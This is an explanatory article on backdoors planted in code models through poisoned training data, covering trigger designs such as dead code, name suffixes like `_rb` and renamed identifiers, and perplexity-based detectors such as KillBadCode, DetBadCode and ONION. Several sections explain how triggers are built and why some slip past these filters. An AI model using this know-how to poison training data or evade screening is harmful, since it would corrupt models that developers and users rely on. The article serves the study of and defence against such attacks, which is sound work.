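# Finding trigger tokens in poisoned source code by how predictable the code is

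## What poisoned training code looks like

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and outputs a judgement about it, a ranking, or more code. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model give an output an attacker chose in advance whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Attackers usually plant the rule by data poisoning, which means publishing samples that contain both the trigger and the chosen output, then waiting for somebody to train a model on them.

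Programmers write repetitive code, so a language model trained on enough of it can predict what comes next fairly well. A trigger is often harder to predict than the code around it, and several detectors use this difference to screen datasets before training. How well the screening works depends largely on which trigger the attacker chose.

### The tasks and the data

Four tasks recur in the research. In defect detection, the model reads a function and outputs 1 if it contains a vulnerability and 0 otherwise. In clone detection, it reads two functions and outputs whether they do the same thing, which helps find duplicated or plagiarised code. In code repair, it reads a buggy function and writes a corrected one. In code search, the model turns an English query and every snippet in a collection into vectors, and the search engine returns the snippets whose vectors are nearest to the query's.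 Training moves each snippet's vector close to the vector of its description.

Researchers usually take a network such as CodeBERT, which has already learned general patterns from code and comments, and train it further on a dataset for the task. For defect detection, that dataset is Devign, which has 21,854 training functions in C, each labelled defective or non-defective.

Training datasets for code models come from public repositories, forums and benchmarks, so an attacker can poison them by publishing code. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how this might happen. The attacker uploads a repository and uses fake accounts to raise its star count, and a practitioner who crawls every repository above some number of stars then collects it. The attacker could also publish a doctored copy of a known benchmark. Neither method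 requires access to the model or the training run.

### One function, followed through

Li and colleagues illustrate the attack with a function called `getConnection`, which opens a connection with version 2 of the SSL protocol. That version is insecure, so the right label is "defective". The attacker adds one line, `int ret_val_ = 1726`, and changes the label to "non-defective". The line declares a variable that nothing afterwards uses, which makes it dead code: code that never runs, or whose result never matters. (The illustration drops a C declaration into a Python function. The actual defect-detection experiments used C throughout.)

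Suppose the attacker does this to 2% of the training set, about 437 functions in Devign. These functions have little in common except the added line and the false label, so the model learns to associate the line with the label. It still outputs "defective" for the plain `getConnection`, but outputs "non-defective" when the line is added. A model trained on clean data gives the same answer with or without the line. With triggers of this kind, Li and colleagues produced the attacker's chosen output on 99.42% of the inputs they tested. CodeBERT's accuracy on clean functions was 63.07% both before and after the poisoning, so an owner who only checked accuracy on a clean test set would not detect the attack.

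The same method applies to the other tasks. For clone detection, Li and colleagues rename one of two equivalent functions from `copyFile` to `testo_init`, and the poisoned model outputs "non-clone", which could help a plagiarist hide copied code. For code repair, the trigger makes the model write a preset piece of malicious code instead of the correction.

Code search has no labels for an attacker to falsify. In *You See What I Want You to See*, Wan and colleagues (2022) instead chose a target word, "file", and added a few lines of useless logging code to training snippets whose descriptions contain that word. The model learned to associate the logging code with queries about files. An attacker can then add the same lines to a flawed snippet, such as one that never closes the file it opens. In one search model, this raised the average rank of such snippets from the middle of the results to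 the top 4.43%.

*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) defines a backdoor generally as a pair of functions. The trigger operation $t$ slightly changes an input $x$, and the target operation $r$ turns the right answer $y$ into the one the attacker wants. The more probable it is that $F(t(x)) = r(y)$, the more successful the attack on a model $F$. The backdoor is easy to plant if $r$ gives the same answer every time. In the paper's task, predicting a function's name from its body, poisoning 1% of the data with such a backdoor gave success rates above 93% in seven of eight combinations of model, language and trigger, and 78% in the eighth. When $r$ instead modified the correct name by putting the word "new" in front of it, success stayed below 70% even with 10% of the data poisoned.

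More recent attacks need far fewer samples. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) poisoned only 0.1% of Devign, or 21 functions. When those functions were chosen at random, a renamed function as trigger still succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the same renaming on an unpoisoned model. Dead code needed more samples to work as a trigger. With 21 functions it succeeded 60.6% of the time, barely above its baseline of 56.7%. Choosing the 21 functions by how strongly the trigger changed a trial model's output raised the dead-code rate to 70.7%. Standard detection experiments poison 1% or 2% of the data, which is 10 or 20 times as many poisoned samples as this attack used.

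### The triggers that detectors face

The simplest trigger is fixed dead code. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi put the line `if random() < 0: print("fail")` at the start of every poisoned function. Since `random()` never returns a negative number, the message never prints. Compilers may not remove such lines, because their analyses are fairly simple. Even at its highest optimisation level, the industrial C compiler Clang cannot detect that `sin(x) < -2` is always false, and a dedicated verification tool for Java failed on the same example.

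A fixed line has an obvious weakness, which is that anyone who spots it once can search for the rest. Grammar-based dead code avoids this by generating a new statement for each sample. The grammar of Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi works roughly as follows:

- It picks `if` or `while`.
- It builds a condition that compares a mathematical expression (the sine, cosine, exponential or square root of a random number between 0 and 1, or a call to `random()`) with a random number between −100 and 100, making sure that the condition is false.
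- It fills the body with a command that prints a message or raises an exception. The message is one of a dozen words such as "alert" and "crash", or four random letters.

One result, written for Java, is `if (Math.sin(0.52) == -28) throw new Exception("alert")`. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi expected these triggers to be harder for a model to learn but found them almost as effective as the fixed line. Two samples rarely share a whole statement, but the same few function names and messages recur, and a detector that counts single tokens (the keywords, symbols and pieces of names that a program splits code into) can notice the repetition.

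People easily notice dead code, however. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed an attack called BadCode with a much smaller trigger, a short suffix on an existing function or variable name, so that `get_credential` becomes `get_credential_rb`. To choose a suffix for a target word such as "file", BadCode counts the code tokens in snippets described with that word, then discards programming keywords and tokens that are also common with other frequent target words. The remaining tokens for "file" include `rb`, the Python mode for reading a file as raw bytes. BadCode then attaches the suffix either to the function's name or to the variable that appears least often. Random suffixes barely worked, presumably because the model had not already associated them with the target word.

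The attack has two versions: the fixed one uses the same suffix in every poisoned sample, and the mixed one picks at random from five. Sun and colleagues measured how far each trigger raised a snippet that started halfway down the search results. The fixed suffix brought it to the top 11.1% on average and the mixed suffixes to the top 23.2%, compared with 27.7% for fixed dead code. They also briefed computer science students on backdoors in ordinary text, then asked them to find 25 poisoned snippets among 100. The students found all 25 when the trigger was grammar-based dead code and 10 when it was a fixed suffix. The study was small (three annotators per group, deciding by majority), but the gap is large. However, the attack poisoned about 5–12% of the training data, compared with 1% or 2% in the standard detection experiments.

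The last family replaces a whole identifier. CodePoisoner, the attack framework of Li and colleagues, renames a method to something like `testo_init` or a variable to `ret_val_`. It can also insert dead code, as in the `getConnection` example, or apply "constant unfolding", which writes a number such as 20 as `(4+6)*2`. Another option uses a language model to write a different trigger for each sample.

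Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, tested their detector KillBadCode on five of these strategies: fixed and grammar-based dead code, fixed and mixed suffixes, and CodePoisoner's renaming. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness*, used the same five as the main test for the extended version, DetBadCode. Both papers left out constant unfolding on the ground that some code contains no constants. Their tests therefore don't cover a trigger made only of numbers, brackets and arithmetic signs, with no odd name in it.

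### Why the attacker cannot insert just anything

An attacker can insert a rare string such as "cf" anywhere in a sentence of ordinary prose and the sentence remains usable as training data, but the same insertion in code can break its syntax. Li and colleagues adapted this attack to code under the name BadNet and ran 500 of its samples through tree-sitter, a tool that parses source code. None of them parsed, whereas all the samples from CodePoisoner's strategies did, 500 from each. Li and colleagues describe the samples that parsed as "compilable", but a parser checks only grammar and would miss an undeclared variable or a type error. Still, the check takes very little compute and removes the crudest triggers before any language model is used.

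Lee and colleagues say that, besides compiling, a trigger must leave the program's behaviour unchanged and be rare in natural code. Li and colleagues disagree about behaviour, arguing that a trigger may change what the code does because nobody runs the snippets in a training set. Their argument seems right when the defender has only isolated functions, but weaker when the poisoned file must first pass a project's own tests.

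Triggers also need to be rare, because a common one would go off by accident and expose the backdoor. The string "cf" appeared in nearly 3% of clean snippets, while CodePoisoner's triggers appeared in none of the 500 that Li and colleagues checked. But a language model trained on ordinary code is bad at predicting strings that such code never contains, so detectors can look for triggers by measuring perplexity.

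### What the defender has and wants

In the KillBadCode paper, Sun and colleagues assume that the defender has the suspect dataset and has not yet trained on it. The defender also has a small amount of clean code in the same programming language, but does not know what kind of trigger to expect or how many samples carry it. The clean code might come from a trusted benchmark or a code-generating model. The assumption that the defender has clean code is probably the weakest, because Li and colleagues include doctored benchmarks among the attacker's options.

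The defender wants to identify the trigger's tokens, use them to find the poisoned samples, and lose as little clean data as possible. KillBadCode deletes the whole sample because cutting out only the tokens would leave a wrong training example, such as the insecure function in the `getConnection` example with its label "non-defective". Every false alarm therefore removes a usable piece of code from the training data.

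### Counting hits and false alarms

Take an invented dataset of 10,000 samples, of which 1% are poisoned, and a detector that flags 585 of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the detector finds (90 of 100, or 90%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it wrongly flags (495 of 9,900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned (90 of 585, or about 15%). Precision is low because clean samples outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1, so even a small FPR produces more false flags than correct ones.

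Precision depends on the share of poisoned samples, so it is hard to compare between experiments unless that share is the same. For the suffix `rb` on Devign, Yuan and colleagues report a recall of 100%, a false positive rate (FPR) of 3.81% and a precision of 96.42%. At their stated poisoning rate of 1%, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of about 21%. The published precision fits a test with roughly as many poisoned samples as clean ones. Recall and FPR do not depend on the share of poison in this way, so they are safer to compare.

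The attack success rate (ASR) measures the trained model, not the detector. It is the share of inputs carrying the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's output, and a good defence should lower it. How low it can go depends on which inputs are counted. Li and colleagues count only functions that the model labels "defective" before the trigger is inserted, and they list clean models at 0%. Lee and colleagues count all truly defective test functions, including those the model gets wrong without a trigger. Since the model's accuracy is about 63%, their clean models already score between 50.8% and 63.4%. Yuan and colleagues report average ASRs on Devign of 30.82% for clean models and 99.24% for poisoned ones, so a defence that brings the ASR to around 30% there has in effect removed the backdoor. In code repair, the output must match the attacker's program exactly, and a clean model's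 ASR is practically zero.

Part of the baseline may come from weaknesses in the clean models themselves. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched models trained on clean data for token sequences that flip their outputs, and found such "natural backdoors" across a range of models and tasks. One apparent cause is dataset bias, in which some ordinary identifiers happen to occur mostly with one label. Screening the data for planted triggers did not reliably remove these weaknesses.

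## Measuring how predictable code is

A detector that looks for surprising tokens can measure surprise with a language model, which assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens. Researchers call the predictability of code its naturalness, and it depends on both the code and the model's training data.

### From counts to perplexity

Let a snippet consist of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$. The chain rule splits the probability of the whole snippet into one factor per token:

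$$p(t_1,\dots,t_N)=p(t_1)\,p(t_2\mid t_1)\,p(t_3\mid t_1,t_2)\cdots p(t_N\mid t_1,\dots,t_{N-1})$$

The rule is exact, but nobody can estimate the later factors by counting, because a long stretch of code seldom occurs twice. An n-gram model therefore keeps only the last $n-1$ tokens of context:

$$p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\approx p(t_i\mid t_{i-n+1},\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A bigram model ($n=2$) uses one preceding token, and a 4-gram model uses three. Training consists of counting token sequences. To estimate the probability of `)` after `buf`, a bigram model divides the number of times `buf )` occurs in the training code by the number of times `buf` occurs.

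Raw counts fail on sequences that the training code doesn't contain. *On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012), which introduced the idea of naturalness for code, gives the example of a trigram model with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The model has $10^{12}$ probabilities to estimate, but even the biggest software systems have only about $10^8$ tokens. Most trigrams therefore never appear in training and get a probability of zero, and so does any snippet that contains one of them.

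Smoothing fixes this by moving some probability from sequences that occurred in training to sequences that did not. Hindle and colleagues got good results on code with a method called Kneser–Ney smoothing, which for bigrams is:

$$p(b\mid a)=\frac{\max(c(ab)-D,\,0)}{c(a)}+\lambda(a)\,p_{\text{cont}}(b)$$

Here $c$ counts occurrences in the training code, $D$ is a fixed discount between 0 and 1, and $\lambda(a)$ is the share of probability that the discount frees. Suppose `buf` occurs 1,000 times and 200 different tokens follow it. With $D=0.75$, subtracting 0.75 from each of the 200 counts frees 150/1,000, or 15%, of the probability. The method then divides that 15% among tokens in proportion to $p_{\text{cont}}(b)$, which is larger for tokens that have followed many different tokens. A closing bracket gets a large share, and a token that has only followed one other token gets very little.

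The model also needs a way to assign probabilities to tokens that never occur in the training code. The usual method, which *CODEBERT-NT* (Khanfir, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) describes, replaces every token that occurs fewer than $k$ times with one shared placeholder and gives that placeholder a probability. This makes trigger detection harder if the model treats whole names as tokens, because a harmless name it has not seen and an attacker's `ret_val_` both become the placeholder and look equally surprising in the same context. Splitting names into pieces reduces this problem.

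The surprisal of a token is $-\log_2$ of its probability, measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 costs 10. Cross-entropy is the average cost per token, and perplexity turns that average back into a number of choices:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(t_i\mid t_{i-n+1},\dots,t_{i-1}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=2^{H}$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were picking each token from eight equally likely ones. Cross-entropy cannot fall below 0, so perplexity cannot fall below 1. Each extra bit of cross-entropy doubles the perplexity.

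### One line, worked by hand

Take the line `return size(buf);` and an invented bigram model with these probabilities:

| Previous token | Next token | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of line) | `return` | 1/8 | 3 |
| `return` | `size` | 1/64 | 6 |
| `size` | `(` | 1/2 | 1 |
| `(` | `buf` | 1/32 | 5 |
| `buf` | `)` | 1/4 | 2 |
| `)` | `;` | 1/2 | 1 |

The six tokens total 18 bits, so the cross-entropy is 18/6 = 3 bits per token and the perplexity is $2^3 = 8$. The two names account for 11 of the 18 bits.

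Now an attacker adds the suffix `_rb`, so that the line becomes `return size(buf_rb);`. Suppose the tokenizer splits the new name into `buf` and `_rb`. The pair `buf _rb` never occurred in training, and smoothing gives it a probability of 1/512, or 9 bits. The model also has no data on what follows `_rb`, so it uses a general estimate for `)`, say 1/8, or 3 bits. These 12 bits replace the 2 bits that `)` contributed before. The total is now 28 bits over seven tokens, which gives a cross-entropy of 4 bits and a perplexity of 16. The suffix has doubled the perplexity of the line, and 1 of the 10 extra bits comes from the bracket after it.

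### Why the division by length matters

Detectors in this family score a token by deleting it and measuring how far the cross-entropy falls. In the DetBadCode paper, Yuan and colleagues give cross-entropy as a sum over tokens, without the factor $1/N$. Leaving out this factor would only rescale the result if the number of tokens stayed fixed. Deleting a token changes that number, so the scores from the sum and the average differ by more than scale.

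The table below shows the effect of deleting each token of the poisoned line in turn. Deleting a token removes its surprisal and that of the next token, then adds the surprisal of the new pair this creates. The surprisals of the new pairs are again invented, except for `buf )`, which comes from the first table.

| Deleted token | Cost of new pair | Sum after deletion | Fall in sum (from 28) | Average after deletion | Fall in average (from 4) |
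|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 7 | 26 | 2 | 4.33 | −0.33 |
| `size` | 4 | 25 | 3 | 4.17 | −0.17 |
| `(` | 10 | 32 | −4 | 5.33 | −1.33 |
| `buf` | 9 | 23 | 5 | 3.83 | 0.17 |
| `_rb` | 2 | 18 | 10 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| `)` | 3 | 27 | 1 | 4.50 | −0.50 |
| `;` | none | 27 | 1 | 4.50 | −0.50 |

With the sum, six of the seven tokens look suspicious, because a shorter line usually costs less. With the average, only `_rb` and its neighbour `buf` do. If a deletion lowers the sum by $d$ bits, a little algebra shows that the average falls by

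$$\frac{d-H}{N-1}$$

where $H$ and $N$ belong to the line before the deletion. So a token gets a positive score only if deleting it saves more bits than an average token costs. That is a sensible test for an odd token, and the plain sum doesn't apply it.

The error would get worse over a whole dataset, because DetBadCode adds up each token's positive scores across all samples. Deleting the last token of a snippet can never raise the sum, since nothing follows it. In a C function, the last token is a closing brace. If deleting that brace lowered the sum by 1 bit in each of Devign's 21,854 training functions, the brace's total score would be about ten times that of a suffix planted in 1% of them and scoring 10 bits each time.

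The missing division by length is probably a misprint, since the paper's overview diagram includes it and the published detection results would be hard to explain if punctuation dominated the scores. But a detector reimplemented from the printed equation would perform much worse. Khanfir and colleagues print a variant that divides by $n$, which they define as the order of the n-gram model. That order is constant, so dividing by it doesn't correct for changes in length either.

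### How predictable code is

Hindle and colleagues measured the cross-entropy of ten Java projects and two standard collections of English text. They removed comments from the code, trained n-gram models on 90% of the lines of each corpus, and tested them on the remaining 10%, averaging over ten such splits. The cross-entropy of English fell from about 10 bits per token with no context to just under 8 bits with long contexts. Java's fell below 2 bits in some cases. Most of the improvement came from the first two or three tokens of context.

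A cross-entropy of 8 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 256, and 2 bits to a perplexity of 4. If all the distinct tokens in a Java project were equally likely, its cross-entropy would be between 13 and 17 bits, depending on the project.

Part of this regularity is specific to the project rather than to Java. When Hindle and colleagues trained a trigram model on one project and tested it on the other nine, the cross-entropy was always higher than within the project. They also found that cross-entropy was lower within groups of Ubuntu applications, such as mail or graphics programs (roughly 3 to 4.5 bits), than across groups (a median between 5 and 5.5 bits). A clean function can therefore look unusual because it comes from a kind of software that wasn't in the model's training data.

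Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019) later confirmed the gap between code and English in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*. Using n-gram models, they found that Java takes around 3 to 4 fewer bits per token than English, which makes it 8 to 16 times more predictable. The obvious explanation is Java's small, strict syntax. A model can learn that `(` follows `while` without learning anything about programmers.

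Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, tested this explanation in two ways. They first compared about 17 million tokens of Java with a similar amount of English. Under a trigram model, Java was about 3 bits more predictable at the median. The gap grew to 5.4 bits when they added a cache, which gives extra weight to sequences that occurred in the last few thousand tokens. The cache helped with Java because programmers reuse the same names within a file, but it did not help with English. C, Clojure, Ruby and Haskell were also more predictable than English, with Haskell the closest to it.

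In one test, they deleted the words and symbols that mainly serve the grammar: keywords, operators and punctuation from Java, and punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" from English. If grammar explained the whole gap, the gap should have shrunk. It widened to between 5.5 and 7.4 bits, depending on the model.

In the other test, they supplied the grammar by training models on the written-out parse trees of each English sentence and Java file. They measured the surprisal of the original tokens only. This time the gap between English and Java did shrink. With neural models, it fell from about 3.4–4.1 bits on the plain text to 0.8–0.9 bits. Given the trees, the larger neural model predicted 23.4% of the Java tokens with complete certainty, compared with about 5% of the English ones.

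Casalnuovo and colleagues conclude that grammar explains some but not all of the difference, though the parse tree results would also support saying "most of it". The parse tree and keyword tests don't contradict each other, since parse trees carry far more grammatical information than a list of keywords, but together they make it hard to give a single figure for how much grammar contributes.

The rest may come from habit. A programmer can write `i = i + 1` or `i = 1 + i` to the same effect, but nearly everyone writes the former. In 2019, Casalnuovo and colleagues took Java and Python code that their language models had not seen and rewrote expressions without changing the meaning, for example by swapping the sides of a comparison or adding unnecessary brackets. The models generally assigned the rewritten code a lower probability than the original. People recruited online also tended to prefer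 the version that the model rated as more probable.

A trigger condition such as `rand() < 0` is grammatically valid, so checking the grammar alone won't expose it. A model trained on the code programmers usually write can assign it a low probability because it is unusual.

### Names carry most of the surprise

Averaging predictability over all tokens hides large differences between kinds of token. In *Natural Software Revisited*, Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019) argued that earlier studies had overstated the predictability of code by counting syntax tokens, which are easy to guess. They found that code without these tokens is only slightly more predictable than English, and about as repetitive as the English in Stack Overflow answers.

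The thesis behind that paper, Rahman's *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code* (2018), gives detailed figures for 134 open-source projects in seven languages, with more than 20 million tokens per language. In Java, separators such as brackets and semicolons made up 44% of all tokens, keywords 9% and operators 6%. Removing this 59% raised the cross-entropy (bits per token) of the rest by 67% for a bigram model and 95% for a 4-gram model. With contexts of two tokens or more, the cross-entropy of English was 2.7 to 2.9 times that of Java before the removal and 1.4 to 1.5 times afterwards.

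This appears to contradict Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, who found that the gap between code and English widened when they removed the syntax words. Casalnuovo and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in how the two groups removed those words. The choice of measure could also matter, because Rahman compares ratios of averages while the 2018 study compares differences between medians, and a difference in bits can grow while the ratio shrinks. Finding triggers doesn't require settling the comparison with English, since both groups found that the words left after the removal are harder to predict than the full text.

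Those words are mostly identifiers, the names of variables, functions and types, along with some numbers and strings. In *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion*, Weyssow, Sahraoui and colleagues (2020) also summarise the finding by saying that variable and function names are mainly responsible for the entropy of code. In Rahman's Java figures, if the 41% of tokens left after removing syntax tokens each carry 1.95 times the overall average number of bits, they account for about 80% of all the bits. This is only approximate, because deleting the syntax tokens also changes the context in which a model predicts the names.

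Some names are easier to predict than others. Rahman also measured sequences made only of names from Java's standard library and found them clearly more predictable than English, because programs open and close a file in much the same way whatever their purpose. The names that are hard to predict are the ones programmers make up for their own projects.

An attacker who changes a name is therefore changing a part of the code that is normally hard to predict. In the worked example, `size` had 6 bits of surprise and `buf` had 5, so 9 bits for `_rb` is high but not extraordinary, and a real function may contain several unaltered names with more. A renamed variable adds surprise wherever it appears, so the total also depends on how often it occurs. BadCode can limit this by attaching its suffix to the least frequent variable in the function.

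Inserting the statement `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");` adds about 13 tokens. Some are easy to predict, such as the final semicolon, but the call to `rand`, the comparison with zero and the message are all unusual in their context. The statement also changes the context of the token that follows it. It should therefore raise a function's cross-entropy by more than a suffix does, even if none of its tokens is as rare as `rb`.

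### Why one threshold per snippet fails

Sun and colleagues checked this on Devign before they built KillBadCode. They trained an n-gram model on a small number of clean functions, then made two poisoned copies of those functions, one with the token `rb` and one with the dead-code line above. When they scored all three sets with the model, both poisoned sets shifted towards higher perplexity, and the shift was larger for the dead code.

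The distributions still overlapped heavily, and Sun and colleagues could not find a threshold that separated poisoned functions from clean ones for either trigger. If anything, the test was easier than the real task. According to the paper, the model scored its own training functions, both with and without a trigger. A model predicts its training code unusually well, so a foreign token should stand out more there than in a function it has not seen.

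(The paper calls these scores perplexities, but they can't all be perplexities in the usual sense. It gives the token `rb` an average "perplexity" of 0.0490, for instance, and a true perplexity is never below 1. The direction of the shifts is still informative, but the sizes don't convert into bits.)

In a smaller comparison, Sun and colleagues scored 20 clean functions with and without dead code written by the original programmers, and 20 poisoned functions with and without the attacker's dead code. The difference in score was −0.267 for the clean functions and 0.150 for the poisoned ones. Their explanation is that a programmer's unused statement usually refers to things in the surrounding function, while an attacker's does not. The result is plausible but weak, because each group had only 20 functions and the paper's one example of natural dead code doesn't look dead. It prints "No discount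 applied" when the discount type is "none", which could easily happen.

The overlap comes from averaging over tokens. A clean function of 200 tokens with a cross-entropy of 3 bits per token has a total of 600 bits and a perplexity of 8. A suffix that adds one token and 10 bits raises the average to 610/201, or 3.03 bits, and the perplexity to about 8.2, whereas the same suffix doubled the perplexity of a six-token line. Adding a dead statement of 13 tokens at 6 bits each to the clean function instead raises the average to 678/213, or 3.18 bits, and the perplexity to about 9.1.

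The predictability of clean code varies by much more than the 0.03-bit shift from poisoning. In the Ubuntu applications that Hindle and colleagues measured, the averages for whole groups of programs differed by more than one bit, and single functions should vary even more. Buggy code also tends to be less predictable than correct code, which makes detection harder in a dataset of defective functions. A threshold low enough to catch a shift that small would flag a large share of the clean functions, and one high enough to avoid this would miss most of the poisoned ones.

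## Scoring each token in a single snippet: ONION applied to code

Even a very surprising trigger can barely change a function's average, so a detector may do better by looking at tokens one at a time. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) did this for English text by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the perplexity fell. Several groups have since tried the method on code, mostly with poor results, partly because a trigger in code is often a whole statement, and partly because ONION was built to clean the inputs of a finished model, which is easier than screening a training set.

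### The method on English text

ONION needs a text of words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and a language model, which in the original was GPT-2. It computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text. Then it deletes word $w_i$, computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains, and gives the word the score

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

This is a deletion score measured in perplexity. ONION computes it for every word, removes the words that score above a threshold $t_s$, and passes the shortened text to the possibly backdoored model. Qi and colleagues use a validation set to choose the smallest positive $t_s$ that doesn't hurt the model's accuracy on normal texts.

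One of their examples is a film review that ends "frowns on mn more than a few faces" after the attacker inserts the trigger "mn". The trigger and one harmless word, "screen", score above the threshold, so ONION deletes both. The backdoor stays inactive, and the model can still classify the review without "screen".

Averaged over the attacks, datasets and models that Qi and colleagues tested, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and accuracy on normal texts by about 1 point. They looked more closely at a rare-word trigger in short film reviews. ONION removed the trigger from 690 of 912 poisoned reviews, and the attack then succeeded on 18% of them. It succeeded on all 222 reviews where ONION missed the trigger. ONION also removed an average of 0.63 ordinary words from each clean review, mostly rare ones, with little effect on accuracy.

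The method suits this kind of trigger because "mn" has no connection with the words around it, so deleting it restores the sentence the reviewer wrote. The texts are also short, so averaging dilutes the trigger much less than in a long function. A trigger that adds 20 bits to a 20-word sentence with a perplexity of 256 scores about 124. In a 200-token function with a perplexity of 8, the same 20 bits give a score of only 0.5. Long English texts are also a problem. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION could not defend a model trained on full-length film reviews.

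### From cleaning inputs to screening a dataset

A false alarm removes only one word when ONION cleans inputs, but it removes the whole sample when ONION screens training data and the defender discards every suspicious sample.

In the detailed film-review results, ONION deleted at least one word from 709 of the 912 poisoned reviews (78%) and from 524 of the 1,821 clean ones (29%). A rule that discarded every review with a deletion would therefore have a recall of 78% and a false positive rate of 29%. These figures are for English text and a trigger that suits the method. If 1% of the reviews were poisoned, fewer than 3 in every 100 discarded reviews would be poisoned.

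Code makes this worse because snippets contain many tokens, and each one can cause a false alarm. Suppose an ordinary token has a 0.5% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that a clean snippet of 150 tokens contains at least one such token is then $1-0.995^{150}$, or about 53%. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses ONION slightly differently and turns a large change in perplexity into an anomaly score for the whole text, but a defender still has to choose a threshold for that score.

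In the main tests of ONION on code, Li and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both adapted it to filter training data, while Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) kept it as an input filter in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*.

| Test | Language model | Cut-off | What ONION filters | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CodeGPT | score above 10 | training data | 2% |
| Yang and colleagues | CodeGPT, CodeBERT or the backdoored model | the highest-scoring tokens | inputs | 5% |
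| Sun and colleagues | CodeLlama-7B | score above 0 | training data | 1% |

CodeGPT has the same architecture as GPT-2 but was trained on source code. CodeLlama-7B is a much larger code model, with about 7 billion parameters.

A cut-off of 10 cannot flag any token in a snippet with a perplexity of 11 or less, because perplexity is never below 1. A cut-off of 0 flags every token whose removal lowers perplexity at all, including many harmless ones. Sun and colleagues attribute the value 0 to the original ONION paper, but in that paper Qi and colleagues tuned a positive cut-off, so using 0 raises more false alarms than the original design would.

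### Why deleting one token misses a whole statement

Sun and colleagues show ONION's scores for a C function containing the grammar-based trigger `if (exp(0.94) >= 11) print("exception");`. The condition is always false, since $e^{0.94}$ is about 2.56. Every token of the trigger scores below zero. Some tokens outside the trigger, including `static` and `uint8_t` (an 8-bit integer type), score above zero. At a threshold of 0, ONION would flag those tokens and miss the entire trigger.

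The statement is out of place, but it is well-formed C. Removing `>=` leaves `exp(0.94) 11`, which no programmer would write, and removing a bracket leaves the brackets unbalanced. The damaged statement is more surprising than the complete one, so the perplexity rises and the token gets a negative score. By contrast, deleting `static` from a function declaration leaves ordinary code, because C allows the declaration without it.

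In a hypothetical example, adding the trigger's 14 tokens, which total 70 bits, to the earlier clean function of 200 tokens and 600 bits brings the average to 670/214, or 3.13 bits per token. A token then gets a positive score only if deleting it lowers the total by more than 3.13 bits.

| Deleted token | Its own cost | Cost of the affected tokens before | Their cost after | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
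| `>=` | 3 | 8 | 16 | −5 |
| `exp` | 10 | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| `static` | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

Only `static` gets a positive score. Even `exp`, a rare token here, does not. Removing it turns the condition into `(0.94) >= 11`, a comparison between two constants, and the number 0.94 is harder to predict there than inside a call to `exp`.

Deleting the whole trigger would give a different answer. When a deletion removes $m$ tokens instead of one, the earlier formula for the fall in the average becomes

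$$\frac{d-mH}{N-m}$$

For the trigger, that is $(70-14\times3.13)/200$, or about 0.13 bits per token. The statement is suspicious as a whole, although no single token in it is.

The same problem occurs in English when the trigger is a sentence. Qi and colleagues also tried ONION on training data, deleting the suspicious words but keeping the samples. With BERT as the classifier, this lowered the ASR by 87 points when the trigger was a rare word, but by only 3 points, from 100%, when it was an inserted sentence. ONION removed some of the sentence's words but rarely all of them, and the model learned the remaining words as its trigger.

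An obvious remedy is to search for sets of words to delete. In an appendix, Qi and colleagues tested this on inputs to already trained models, using a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates candidate deletions to find those that give low perplexity. For inserted sentences in news articles, the search lowered BERT's ASR by 91 points, compared with 63 for ordinary ONION. For offensive tweets, the figures were 84 and 41. But the search was slow and removed more useful words. On the film reviews, an unpoisoned BERT lost 6 points of accuracy, compared with less than 1 under ordinary ONION. Qi and colleagues concluded that the search was not better overall, and the tests on code all used the single-token version. The results for inserted sentences suggest that the search was worth testing on code too, since dead code resembles an inserted sentence. A parser could supply the candidate deletions,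 because it identifies where each statement begins and ends.

Replaced names cause a related difficulty. Li and colleagues show a code-repair sample in which the attacker changed the method's name to `ParseFunction`. Deleting the name raised the perplexity, so ONION gave it a low score. Li and colleagues take this to mean that ONION misclassified the trigger as a real word. But deleting almost any method name from its declaration would break the code, so the low score may have little to do with the choice of `ParseFunction`.

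A renamed variable also occurs in several places, so deleting one occurrence leaves the others. *BadPre* (2021) tested repetition in English text. Placing two trigger words side by side got most poisoned sentences past ONION, which usually removed only one of them.

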